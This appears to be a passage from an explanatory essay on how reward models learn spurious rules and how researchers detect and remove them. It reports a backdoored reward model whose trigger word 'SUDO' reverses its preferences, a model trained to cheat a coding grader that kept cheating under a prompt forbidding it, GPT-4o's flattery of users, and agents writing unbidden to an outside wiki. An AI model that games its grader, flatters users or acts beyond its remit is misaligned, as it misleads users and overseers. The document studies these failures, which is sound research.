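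Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of lists because their accuracies were close, so the pair isn't typical. In the training data, half of DeepSeek's principles applied to about 2% of pairs or fewer, and half of GPT-4o mini's applied to about 7% or fewer, so the language model that read the list and made the choices probably relied heavily on its own idea of a good answer.

A list of principles is also an incomplete rule, because it doesn't determine which principle takes priority when two conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote across the principles. Across three datasets and six language models, the two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. Refining the principles raised this to 78%.

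Language models can apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed about which answer it favoured 72% of the time. When the same model judged twice, its judgments matched 80.5% of the time, so randomness explains only some of the disagreement between models.

ARGO's rubrics also don't fully specify how to combine their criteria. Early rubrics for Population B had explicit rules for this, such as a cap on the overall score if an answer ignored a required format. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better, but they did so by leaving the judge to weigh the criteria. The final rubric for Population B requires answers in the user's language, but adds that the wrong language "can be tolerated" if the answer reads naturally. A reader can't tell from the rubric alone how the reward model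 scores a fluent answer in the wrong language.

Developers can partly answer this objection by testing the reward model. If two rubrics fit its scores equally well, they can write answers on which the rubrics disagree and see which rubric matches the new scores. Explanations are therefore easier to narrow down than reward models, because a reward model will score any text immediately, while people's labels are limited and expensive. But this test only helps choose between rubrics that somebody has already proposed, and nobody would have proposed triple spaces after reading a rubric about relevance and tone.

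### Sparse features

Researchers can also look inside the network for ideas about what it has learned. The head computes a score from a few thousand internal numbers. The network usually represents a feature such as politeness or length as a pattern across many of these numbers, and each number is part of many patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns a long list of features, each with its own direction d, and rebuilds the internal numbers x from a few of them at a time:

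x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, and each z measures how active a feature is. Training makes the reconstruction as close to x as possible while keeping almost all the z values at zero. No one specifies the features in advance. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what that feature represents.

If x is the list of numbers that the head takes as input, one can calculate each feature's effect on the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this by taking the dot product of the head's weights w and the feature's direction d. If w · d is 0.5 for a feature that detects lists, an activation of 3 adds 1.5 points to the score. The features never reconstruct x exactly, so some of the variation in scores remains unexplained even with every feature included. The unexplained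 part is small on average but could be large for an unusual answer.

In an early, informal study from 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a public reward model with about 7 billion parameters and obtained about 32,000 features per layer. They took the 2,000 labelled pairs with the largest score gaps, estimated which 300 features mattered most, and switched those off one at a time. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the scores of answers with web addresses, and some raised the scores of answers that conceded the user was right. The researchers used these features to raise the score of a correct answer about the capital of France by adding "Thank you. No problem!"

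Switching off the features usually removed only part of these effects, so something else in the network was contributing. The reward model was also a poor one, and its crude patterns are weak evidence about current models. Readers objected at the time that someone might have noticed the same patterns by reading the model's highest-scoring answers, and the study didn't test this.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built sparse features into the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million passages of web text. They then discarded the layers above that layer, attached a head to the features, and trained the head and the lower layers on preference labels. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features can be active for any answer. The score is the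 sum of each feature's activation times its weight, so each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated.

This design didn't make the reward model less accurate. The model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork model built on a full-sized Llama. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4%. The sparse features therefore helped the model predict preferences, but that doesn't mean people understand them correctly.

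GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and some fit only loosely. A positively weighted feature described as "ethical considerations" was active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A negatively weighted feature described as "derogatory and offensive" was active on a fairly harmless joke about tourists in a bar. Another positively weighted feature covers calculations and programming. Nothing in its example texts suggests that it depends on the calculation being right, so a policy might earn the same points with a wrong answer that looked carefully worked out.

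*SparseRM* (2025) reports that, in a Gemma model, four of the ten most prominent features for telling truthful answers from false ones concern whether a statement is correct. Another of the ten concerns concluding or summarising statements. Truthful answers in that dataset may well end with a summary more often, but false answers can also end with one.

### Nineteen labelled heads

ArmoRM, a public reward model based on Llama 3 8B, is built with 19 labeled heads, including helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each head for a given prompt. An informal audit in 2026 tested whether each head, on its own, gave a higher score to the answer that people preferred. To pass, a head had to be right on at least 65% of pairs and meet two statistical criteria.

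On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpfulness and harm, only the readability head passed, with 71.1% accuracy. The safety head was right 52.0% of the time and the helpfulness head 42.9%. On RewardBench, 17 heads passed. On HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, 18 passed, all except the readability head.

The difference between the two datasets is smaller than it looks from these counts. At least four of the heads that passed on HelpSteer2 were below the 65% threshold, including verbosity at 57.8%. Under the same looser standard, the depth and truthfulness heads might also have passed on HH-RLHF, where they scored about 61% and 60%. But the helpfulness head went from worse than chance on HH-RLHF to 65.2% on HelpSteer2, so the choice of dataset clearly matters.

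Neither result shows whether the heads' labels are right. A verbosity head that disagrees with people's choices may still measure verbosity perfectly if those people preferred shorter answers. And if nearly every head predicts the better answer, the heads may all measure general quality under different names. The rank correlation between scores was 0.94 for the helpfulness and correctness heads and 0.86 for the safety and honesty heads.

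HelpSteer2 allows a better test because people rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The audit therefore included pairs whose answers differed a lot on one rating and little on the others.

| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
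| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity label is accurate, and the complexity label probably is too, although the evidence for it comes from only 35 pairs. The helpfulness label is doubtful, because on the 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head was right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the helpfulness head. A developer who increased the weight on "helpfulness" couldn't be sure of rewarding only helpfulness.

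### Patterns in the preference data

A third approach is to look for patterns in the labels before training a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets. A separate network turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the autoencoder learned features of the difference between the two lists in a pair. It used only 32 features per dataset, and about four were active for any pair. A language model described the features, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

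These few features recovered, on average, 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where people explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the result applies mainly to matters of taste and values.

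The method can find a spurious rule before any model learns it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. About 75% of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A rule that penalises any mention of sustainability would fit these labels well but would be absurd when a user asks how to reduce household waste.

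Nobody has shown that a reward model trained on that dataset learns this rule. Movva and colleagues have stronger evidence for a pattern in LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Refusing a request there lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. A reward model trained on these preferences picked the safe answer to only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 46.2% after the researchers reversed up to 1,000 labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, which shows that the pattern had influenced what the model learned.

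*UNMASK* describes a program that tests separately which superficial patterns predict the labels in a dataset and which of them a trained model uses. A language model proposes the patterns and writes each one as short code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and again in another. It then has a language model edit texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and measures how the trained model's prediction changes.

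In the main test, networks decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data, and RoBERTa, a later network, relied on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest patterns, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". That combination multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten, but removing it had no reliable effect on either network.

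The program searched RewardBench 2 for patterns but didn't test whether any reward model used them. In the section on precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate patterns reliably predicted the correct answer. This is encouraging, since a program checks most of those answers, but the search can only find patterns that fit into a line of code. A tendency to sound wise, for example, would be hard to express that way.

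### Changing a feature and observing the score

When many explanations fit the same scores, the most convincing way to defend one is to test what it predicts will happen when somebody changes something. If a feature raises the score, removing it should lower the score by about the predicted amount. Two explanations that fit every existing pair equally well will often imply different effects. The test results also have some of the independence that Daniels required, because they don't come from how well the explanation matched the original scores. In one successful test of this kind, null-space projection removed the direction for hedging and restored most of the lost accuracy.

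Zhang and colleagues tested a safety feature in their sparse reward model by multiplying its weight by a constant and rescoring the answers in RewardBench 2. The scores of correct answers to safety prompts rose clearly. That rise follows from the arithmetic, so the informative result is that the scores of other answers hardly changed. But most correct answers to the safety prompts are refusals, so a feature for refusals of any kind would probably have produced similar results.

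*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) contains a harder test. The researchers took pairs that four reward models ranked correctly and altered the text until the models ranked them wrongly. In one method, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each answer that most affected the score. In another, the researchers added a warning that the better answer might be harmful and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. One of the reward models had deliberately corrupted training data, and the word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed its preferences. (Some of the other reversals may be reasonable. Rewording can change an answer's tone, and a person might also hesitate over an answer that came with a warning.)

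The next test was whether a small classifier could tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For reworded pairs from HH-RLHF, scored by a Skywork model based on Llama, it was right 94.6% of the time using sparse features, but only 50.9% using the raw internal numbers. The sparse features need not be the cause of the wrong ranking, though, since the classifier might be detecting GPT-4o's writing style.

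The researchers suppressed the features that the alterations had activated most. They also trained a separate correction that adjusts the score using all the sparse features. The table shows the share of altered HH-RLHF pairs that each reward model then ranked correctly. Before these changes, the share was zero for every model.

| Reward model | Alteration | After suppressing features | After the trained correction |
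|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Rewording | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | Added sentences | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Corrupted model | Rewording | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Corrupted model | Added sentences | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Corrupted model | Trigger word | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Suppressing the features almost completely undid the effect of the trigger word, which is good evidence that those features caused it. Suppression usually failed to undo the effect of rewording, even though the classifier could detect rewording very reliably. Either the researchers suppressed the wrong features or the cause was spread over too many features. The trained correction is weaker evidence about causes, because the researchers trained it to put such pairs in the right order.

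Suppression also did some damage, as null-space projection sometimes did. Afterwards, the Skywork model misranked about 15% of the unaltered test pairs, all of which it had ranked correctly before. This damage is hard to predict from the features' short descriptions. *SteerRM* applies the same approach to formatting, using pairs of answers with different formats to find the features to suppress.

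An ARGO rubric isn't part of the reward model, so developers can't test it by editing it. Deleting the line about accepting the user's premise would change only the judge. To test that line, developers would have to edit answers instead. For example, they could rewrite a reply that corrects a user's mistake so that it goes along with the mistake, then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Sodhi and colleagues suggest using edited rubrics to train a policy against a judge that follows them, but they say it is still unclear whether removing an unwanted criterion from the rubric would remove the unwanted behaviour from the policy.

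## Unintended rewards in ChatGPT

Most of the reward models described so far were public or built for research. Companies rarely explain what the rewards behind their products have learned, but OpenAI has published accounts of two failures in ChatGPT. In one, a reward favoured metaphors about goblins. In the other, a change to the mix of rewards made the model flatter its users.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the first clear signs of ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming.

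With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed ChatGPT mentioning creatures much more often. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one called "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, described a playful mentor who is passionate about science and uses humor to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* adds that mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy and 737% under "Quirky" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional".

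A prompt that asks for playful language explains some of this. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was encouraging them.

### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how its reward signals scored training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that didn't. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

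Comparing outputs for the same task was important because a reward might give high scores to fantasy stories, which contain a lot of goblins, without favouring goblins themselves. But outputs for the same task can still differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin is probably more playful in general, and the Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playful answers. A stricter test would delete the goblin and score the answer again, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold text and emojis. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or how large the difference in scores was.

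Nor does it give the number of datasets. (The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If the reward were indifferent and the datasets independent, 16 or more would do so only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.)

The bonus could have been small. Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, an extra 0.2 points for every answer that mentions a goblin would multiply the odds of such an answer by e^(0.2/β), which is about 55 when β is 0.05.

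### How the goblins spread and came back

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked mentions over the course of training, they had grown by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and that reuse of the model's outputs may have reinforced it. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that it or an earlier model wrote. If some of those answers contain goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins more readily and then writes more such answers. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

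Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one system prompt for each model, and then tested the models under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit mostly did not spread, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points lower under other prompts.

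A Nerdy-like prompt might therefore have contained the goblins fairly well by itself, but earlier training can weaken this containment. In one comparison, averaged over three prompts, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 63.5 points. It shrank to 4.8 points when the model had already had goblin training with no system prompt, which is roughly what happens when goblins get into a company's general fine-tuning data.

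Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples, not through a reward. But they also used reinforcement learning to train a model on a coding task whose grader it could cheat. After training under a programmer's prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. A habit that a reward encourages under one prompt can therefore appear just as often under another.

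OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added the instruction "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" unless they are clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted it the day before OpenAI published its explanation. PC Gamer objected that the instruction was a band-aid, which is true because the habit remained in the model's weights. Removing the reward and filtering the data should help later models, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after those changes.

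### What the goblins are evidence of

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. It may have trained a reward model on preference labels, or it may have given a language model a description of the personality and asked it to grade answers, in which case there would be no labels to fit. Even if it used labels, OpenAI doesn't report how well the reward fitted them, so the goblins can't show that a perfect fit to labels produced a bad rule. The case is still evidence that a reward for a general style can favour a few particular words, that a policy can amplify this, and that ordinary monitoring can miss it. According to OpenAI, the habit never showed up as a failed evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

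It's also possible that the reward ranked every individual pair of answers correctly. Suppose a judge compares two explanations of black holes and prefers the one with a goblin metaphor. That may be the right choice for a playful personality, but it becomes a problem when a user sees the fiftieth goblin. Better labels on individual answers wouldn't fix this, because a reward that scores one answer at a time doesn't measure repetition across answers.

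### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a user tested this with a joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the business had potential. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes more serious problems, with the model validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

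OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights can do this even if every signal gives the same scores as before. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal, but 2 points above it on the thumbs signal. The honest answer wins by 0.4 points if the primary and thumbs signals have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering one wins by 0.2 points if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

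Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the launch because of positive signals from users. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's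 tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both recorded what users liked. The testers had a more independent basis for their doubts because they knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, take hands-on testing more seriously, and let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

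Restoring the previous version solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the restored one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. But the April update was in use for only a few days, so those cases provide little evidence about the thumbs signal in particular.

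### Whether the labels were at fault

If people pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed the flattery, the reward matched their clicks accurately. The fault would then lie in the labels, because OpenAI wanted answers that were good for users but collected evidence of what pleased them. The A/B test supports this explanation, and the reaction to GPT-5, a less validating model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, supports it to some extent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes users who complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. But these users may have missed a familiar manner without wanting flattery, and users also complained about the April update.

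The clicks might instead have been mostly right. Users are often correct, and an answer that agrees with a correct claim deserves a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on many such cases could learn to favor agreement in general, which would be a spurious rule learned from sound labels.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for both patterns in three public preference datasets. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

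| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly, and in every dataset the most common result was a tie. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones, so a reward model that learned to flatter from such data would be generalising badly from reasonable labels. Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, had the reverse pattern. Its votes are probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which makes bad labels a slightly more likely explanation for GPT-4o's flattery.

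OpenAI could investigate this by checking how often people approved of responses that agreed with them when they were wrong, but it hasn't published such a breakdown. Both explanations remain plausible, given that ARGO found signs of mild sycophancy in a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences and that open reward models often switch to a user's wrong answer.

### The limits of developers' accounts

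The two published cases don't show how often rewards go wrong, because developers can only report failures that somebody noticed. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to notice, since the word is rare, funny and simple to count, yet OpenAI still took months to find the cause. A reward that made every answer slightly too confident would produce no such obvious sign. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes using reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of unknown failures. That should help find faults that annoy users, but would probably help less with faults they enjoy.

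The developer also chooses what to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Later that month, OpenAI released a framework for reporting such incidents sooner and disclosed six new incidents. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company now intends to publish even when it hasn't explained or fixed the behaviour. That should make the record less selective, but OpenAI still decides which details to include. Its goblin account, for instance, gives a 175% rise in mentions but not how common they were before.

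Neither account describes a control group. To measure the effect of the Nerdy reward, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in that reward, then compare how often they mentioned goblins. For GPT-4o, it would have to remove the thumbs signal and leave the changes to memory and data in place. Training extra copies of a large model is expensive, and a company with a faulty product has good reason to change every suspected cause at once. But if later models stop mentioning goblins, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whether the reward or the fine-tuning data mattered more.

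## Changes to data and training meant to remove spurious rules

Researchers have tried to prevent reward models from learning spurious rules, because tracing a bad reward after a product has misbehaved is slow. More labels of the same kind help little if both the right rule and the wrong one fit them. Each method must therefore add something the original labels lacked, such as new cases, the judges' reasons, or an assumption about how the judges differ.

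### Editing the preferred answer

One way to test whether a reward model relies on formatting is to remove the formatting from an answer and score it again. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test continually during training. For each labelled pair, a program makes several edited versions of the preferred answer, for example with less repetition, plainer formatting or a more neutral tone. It discards versions that share too few words with the original, and edits to mathematics or code must keep every number.

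The score gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The pair's sensitivity is

s = average size of the change in the gap + μ × share of edits that reverse the model's choice,

where μ sets how much a reversal counts. Training multiplies the pair's loss by 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger. Suppose the gap is 1.2 and the only edit reduces it to 0.9. Then s is 0.3, and the pair counts 70% as much as usual. If the edit reduces the gap to −0.1, s is at least 1.3 and the pair counts only 10% as much.

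Liu and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the hard cases in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Guessing gives 50%, so style had been misleading the smaller model, which now does no better than chance. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1. The researchers didn't train a policy against either model.

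Developers have to name the suspect features in advance to write the editing rules. Reweighting also can't add cases that are missing from the data. If the longer answer wins every comparison and the reward model only counts words, every pair may be sensitive enough to get the minimum weight. That would multiply the whole loss by 0.1 without changing which rule minimises it.

When Liu and colleagues added the edited answers as extra training examples, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell slightly, from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on how heavily they weighted the extra examples. This is surprising, because a plainer version of a good answer should still beat a bad one. Perhaps the edits sometimes removed something useful.

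### Penalising named features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure the suspect features. A program calculates each answer's length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. Training penalises any correlation between these measurements and the reward. It also requires a slightly larger score gap when two answers have similar measurements, because the suspect features can't explain the judge's choice between them.

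The resulting reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. The model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an earlier model from the group that assembled its training data. But on RM-Bench's hard cases, where the wrong answer looks better, it still got only 46.9% right, which is worse than chance.

Ye and colleagues also tested two policies built with the reward model. One used it for best-of-8 selection, and the other was trained on pairs it had labelled, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. Both policies won more comparisons against GPT-4's answers than policies based on an ordinary reward model did. This is better evidence than a benchmark score alone, though a language model judged the comparisons and might make the same mistakes as GPT-4o about what counts as flattery.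 The measured features also included creativity and helpfulness, and it is hard to see why a reward model shouldn't favour helpful answers.

### Why balanced data can still teach a length bias

A simpler remedy is to choose training pairs so that preferred answers aren't longer on average than rejected ones, but this can fail even if every label is correct.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on quality and length, and is trained on two preference labels. In the first, the preferred answer is 3 points better and 100 words longer. In the second, it is 1 point better and 100 words shorter. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the smallest weights that give both pairs a score gap of at least 1 are 0.5 for quality and −0.5 for length. Gradient descent tends towards these weights, so the model learns to penalise 100 extra words as much as the loss of one point of quality. It does so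 because penalising length widens the score gap in the second pair, which would be the smaller gap if the model used quality alone.

Theorem 4.1 of *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) covers models that score answers by a weighted sum of features, early enough in training that the score gaps are still small. The best-fitting model will "generically" give a spurious feature some weight, however many labels there are, if the feature differs on average between preferred and rejected answers or is correlated with a feature that matters. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues call the second effect correlation leakage. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style but acknowledges that this doesn't remove the leakage. Leakage might help explain why some reward models penalise padding after their developers have tried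 to remove a preference for length.

The word "generically" allows for exceptions. If the judges' errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a reward model trained on unlimited labels gives length no weight, as in the ideal case that Skalse and colleagues analysed. Real judges' errors are unlikely to fit the formula exactly.

In the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the same researchers tested whether more data helps. They trained a small neural network on labels in which irrelevant features were correlated with quality. When they then reversed the correlation, accuracy was about 25%, whether the network had trained on 2,000 labelled pairs or 128,000.

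### What a tie adds

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in some other way, such as length. Developers can pick the "winner" of each tie at random, or include the pair twice with a different winner each time. If the model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the average loss is

loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)].

The loss on a tie is 0.69 when m, the gap between the two answers' scores, is 0. It is 0.81 when m is 1 or −1, and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. The loss on a tie therefore rises as either answer's lead grows, whereas the loss on an ordinary label keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows.

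In the earlier quality-and-length example, quality had a weight of 1 and each word a weight of b. A label for an answer that is 1 point better and 50 words shorter allows any b below 0.02. A tie between answers 100 words apart requires 100b to be 0, which allows only b = 0. If we plot the two weights on a graph, an ordinary label allows everything on one side of a line, while a tie allows only the line itself. (Ties alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't show whether quality is good or bad.)

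Adding a single tie of this kind to the two balanced labels would eventually remove the penalty on length. Training can reduce the loss on the ordinary labels towards zero by giving quality more and more weight, whereas any weight on length adds to the loss on the tie. But the tie has no effect at the start of training, when the model scores both answers equally, so a model that trains only briefly may keep much of the penalty.

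The researchers tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, by asking it to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Irrelevant details, such as street number and lobby size, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel after DPO training.

| Training data | Correlation unchanged | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
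|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

DPO trains the model that makes the recommendation, so the policy itself improved here. However, choosing between two hotels is much simpler than writing an answer.

When equally good answers differ in some odd feature, training on them as ties reduces the weight the reward model gives that feature, even if no one has noticed it. But ties would have weakened the Skywork model's preference for triple spaces only if some of the tied answers contained them.

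Ties also help only if someone correctly judges that two answers are equal. Suppose judges overrate length, and call two answers equal when the longer one has 100 extra words but is half a point worse. To give both the same score, the reward model must set b to 0.005, so it learns to overrate length as much as the judges do. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, and the reply conceded that ties can't make a model better than the best judgement available.

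### Choosing which ties to add

Making ties costs money, and some are much more useful than others. In the follow-up *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary labels. They then make a candidate tie from each preferred answer by changing something that shouldn't matter, and have the model score both versions. If the scores are equal, the tie has nothing to correct, so they keep the ties with the largest score differences. They train a new model on these and the original labels.

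For models that score by a weighted sum of features, and under an assumption about how the spurious features vary, a tie's expected benefit is provably proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's score difference. A tie with a difference of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5.

On a version of the hotel task with the correlations reversed, a model trained with 500 ties chosen this way was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a model trained with 500 random ties. In another task, the safe answer was always better, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

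The researchers made the ties by replacing irrelevant hotel details or deleting emojis, so they had to know what was irrelevant. The procedure therefore loses some of the advantage of not having to name the feature. It is also much harder to change the tone or length of an ordinary answer and be sure that its quality stays the same.

### Judges' reasons

Judges' reasons for their choices provide information that no number of bare choices contains. In a task where a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each label. The reward model represents the robot's attempt as a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the reason into a direction ψ. The method splits φ into a part along ψ and a remainder, as null-space projection does, but keeps both parts. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, so it is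 also the sum of a score from each part. In the stricter version, training pushes the score from the part along ψ to predict the judge's choice by itself, and pushes the remainder to score both attempts equally. If the network represents colour in the remainder, an attempt can no longer score higher because the cube is red.

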